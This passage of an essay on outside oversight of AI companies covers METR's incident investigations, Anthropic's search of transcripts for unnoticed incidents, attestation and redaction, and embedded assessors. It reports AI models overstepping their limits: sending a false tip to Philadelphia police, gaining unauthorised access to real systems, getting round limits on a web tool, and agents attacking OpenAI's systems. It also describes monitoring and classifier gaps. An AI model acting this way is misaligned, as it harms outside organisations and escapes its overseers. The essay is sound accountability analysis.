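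Investigators could not answer some questions from the records. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model involved, so METR couldn't test how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances. The agreed scope excluded the agents' use of similar message boards since May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked. METR had earlier proposed that investigations of such incidents should also look for causes. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists some of the questions this would involve, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. An investigator would need training records as well as test logs to answer that question.

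### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reviews cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. It sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching restricted data, and getting around limits on its own web tool. The company said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have.

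One organisation identified itself. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating it might have information about a case. The police first learned of this from Anthropic on 7 October. They then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to officers.

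Establishing this much required both organisations' records. A transcript can show what Claude sent, but not how much time detectives spent following it up. The police records showed what happened to the tip, but the police had not realised that an AI model had written it. For the unnamed organisations, the public has only Anthropic's statement that the impact was minimal.

Anthropic notified the police 81 days after its AI model sent them a bogus tip. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the police complained that the company did not inform them for months. Fortune gives the dates of the tip and the notice but not the day Anthropic found the tip, which would show where the delay occurred. If Anthropic found it on 5 October, the company was slow to detect the problem but quick to report it. If it found the tip in July, somebody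 decided to wait, or nobody was responsible for telling the police. An incident record should therefore include separate dates for the event, the first automatic flag, the first look by a person and the notice to whoever was affected.

Slow detection would not be surprising. On 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A company that reviews 5% of its transcripts has a 95% chance of missing any particular one.

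### Searching for incidents nobody noticed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January.

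The error arose because the company decided where to look based on its beliefs about which tests had internet access, and mistaken beliefs about that access had caused the incidents. A logged connection check from each run would have been a more reliable basis for the search. METR's involvement helped here before METR had read anything, because someone had to put the file together for it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude look more closely at the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

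Finding the four known cases again is a sensible but weak check of the search. A search that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The company also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. It could learn more by planting invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

Reviewers need to search old records in a similar way after a gap in a safeguard. In August 2026, Anthropic also disclosed a gap of about eleven months in a classifier, a program that automatically flags certain kinds of text. The gap changed one of the company's assessments. After any such gap, a reviewer needs to know exactly when it began and ended, and which decisions in between assumed that the classifier was working. An audit trail that links approvals to the safeguards they depend on would identify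 those decisions. Without one, someone has to reread every approval from those months.

### Attestation by someone who has seen the file

Companies have good reasons to keep some records confidential, such as the questions in a weapons test. STREAM allows a developer to leave sensitive details out of its public report if a credible outside party sees them and signs a statement about them, called an attestation.

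Suppose the invented company won't publish its 100 virology questions. It shows them to a biosecurity group, which could sign either of these statements:

- "The company gave us access to its virology test."
- "We read all 100 questions and the run log of 20 February. The published example is typical. Eleven questions contain hints to their own answers. We did not check the grading."

The first is nearly worthless because it doesn't establish that anyone read the questions. The second lets the public see what the group examined, what it found and where its review stopped. It should also disclose who paid for the work and whether the company could change the wording. If it included a fingerprint of the question file, a regulator could later confirm that the company had handed over the same questions.

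An attestation doesn't let outsiders check the reasoning themselves, so they have to trust the signer instead of the company. This is an improvement if the signer has less to gain from a reassuring answer. But a company that chooses its own signer can look for a lenient one, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement.

METR attests to redactions as well as evidence. METR (2026) saw the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, then assessed what the company had removed from the public version. Its four criteria included the scope of the redactions and whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons for them. Readers learn very little from a redaction alone, but much more if someone who has read the hidden text says the reason for hiding it is fair.

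### A speed-up with most of the evidence removed

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic was a much harder test of this approach. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

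METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. In its public report, METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential details that rivals could use to speed up their own work.

The public could still check part of the argument. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures that METR was able to publish:

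| Measure | Rate compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Growth of Anthropic's combined index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall estimate | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A reader can see from this that "about twice" is a fair summary of the index and that the result depends heavily on the method. The 1.4 figure is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' are. Outsiders would probably need more internal data to decide between these explanations.

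Reviewers have even less evidence about the cause of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. If AI's share were 50%, it would be 1.5 times the old rate. The share matters because Anthropic's research threshold covers only acceleration that plausibly comes from AI. Reviewers can check this arithmetic, but the 80% is a judgement that METR itself calls very uncertain.

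METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Brinsa's complaint that the public got the verdict without the evidence is fair for much of what persuaded METR, but slightly overstated, since the index results were published.

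Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Details of how AI speeds up research could help rivals do the same, and anyone who worries about a race between AI companies should be glad if those details stay secret. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. That strengthens the case for a second reader. One trustworthy attestation might have been enough if the evidence had been a single decisive number. Anthropic could show the full report to another evaluator or a government institute and let that organisation publish its own estimate. Anthropic could also promise to release the redacted parts after a fixed time, once they were too old to help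 a competitor.

The redacted report still gave Cotra enough information to conclude, four days before Anthropic said so, that the company had crossed its research threshold. METR had also used its access to review the company's August conclusion about that threshold.

### Assessors who work inside the company

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since made such access more regular. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information,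 but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto their conclusions.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

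In principle, the METR team at Anthropic has more freedom to follow a lead, since an employee can usually look beyond their own project. Such freedom matters because an investigation may need records from outside its agreed scope. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR wanted to check whether agents had edited the message board. It needed transcripts from the days when the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, but those days were out of scope and METR didn't have the transcripts.

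Delays can matter as much as redactions. With a new model about every 110 days, a report published three months late may describe a model the company is about to replace. A company may need a short delay to fix a security flaw before the report reveals it, so the terms should set a maximum delay and the report should disclose how long the delay lasted.

Neither arrangement makes the assessors fully independent. METR takes no payment from the companies for this work, but it needs their permission to do it. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR wrote that its awareness that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI also limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in the private version.

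METR deserves credit for admitting this, and its position is understandable, since an evaluator that loses its access can't tell the public anything new. A financial auditor faces less of this pressure because a listed company that dismisses its auditor has to find another, while an AI company that ends a voluntary arrangement may not have to replace the assessor. Access also doesn't guarantee a good assessment. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

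### Whether companies respond to outside findings

A thorough review may not lead to any changes. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies had acted on outside evaluators' findings. It covered 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. These reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

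Most findings were not warnings that a company could act on. The researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific, proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding.

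They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). They documented some effect on policy, by governments or other policymakers, for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% comes from public records, so the true share of ignored findings could be much lower. A company that fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies have some reasons to do this, since describing a fix can show attackers where to look and crediting a critic can be embarrassing. A company may also have fixed a problem before the report came out because the evaluator had disclosed it privately.

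If a company fixes a fault without disclosing it, outsiders can't tell that anything changed. This problem arose under New York City's hiring law. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a fault was fixed has to test for it again, if she still has access to the model.

Anthropic's August post on its cybersecurity incidents is closer to what the researchers were looking for, because it connects each change to a particular problem, including an incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported. Anthropic added a monitor that can stop a test in real time. It also asked outside partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed. Readers still can't confirm that these changes work.

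A company could routinely add each outside finding to its audit trail, with the name of the person responsible, the company's response and a deadline for checking it. If the company disagrees with a finding, the entry should give the reason. The company could publish a short version and let its auditors see the rest. The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as food, drugs, transport and finance, and concludes that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up could make AI companies' responses more consistent.
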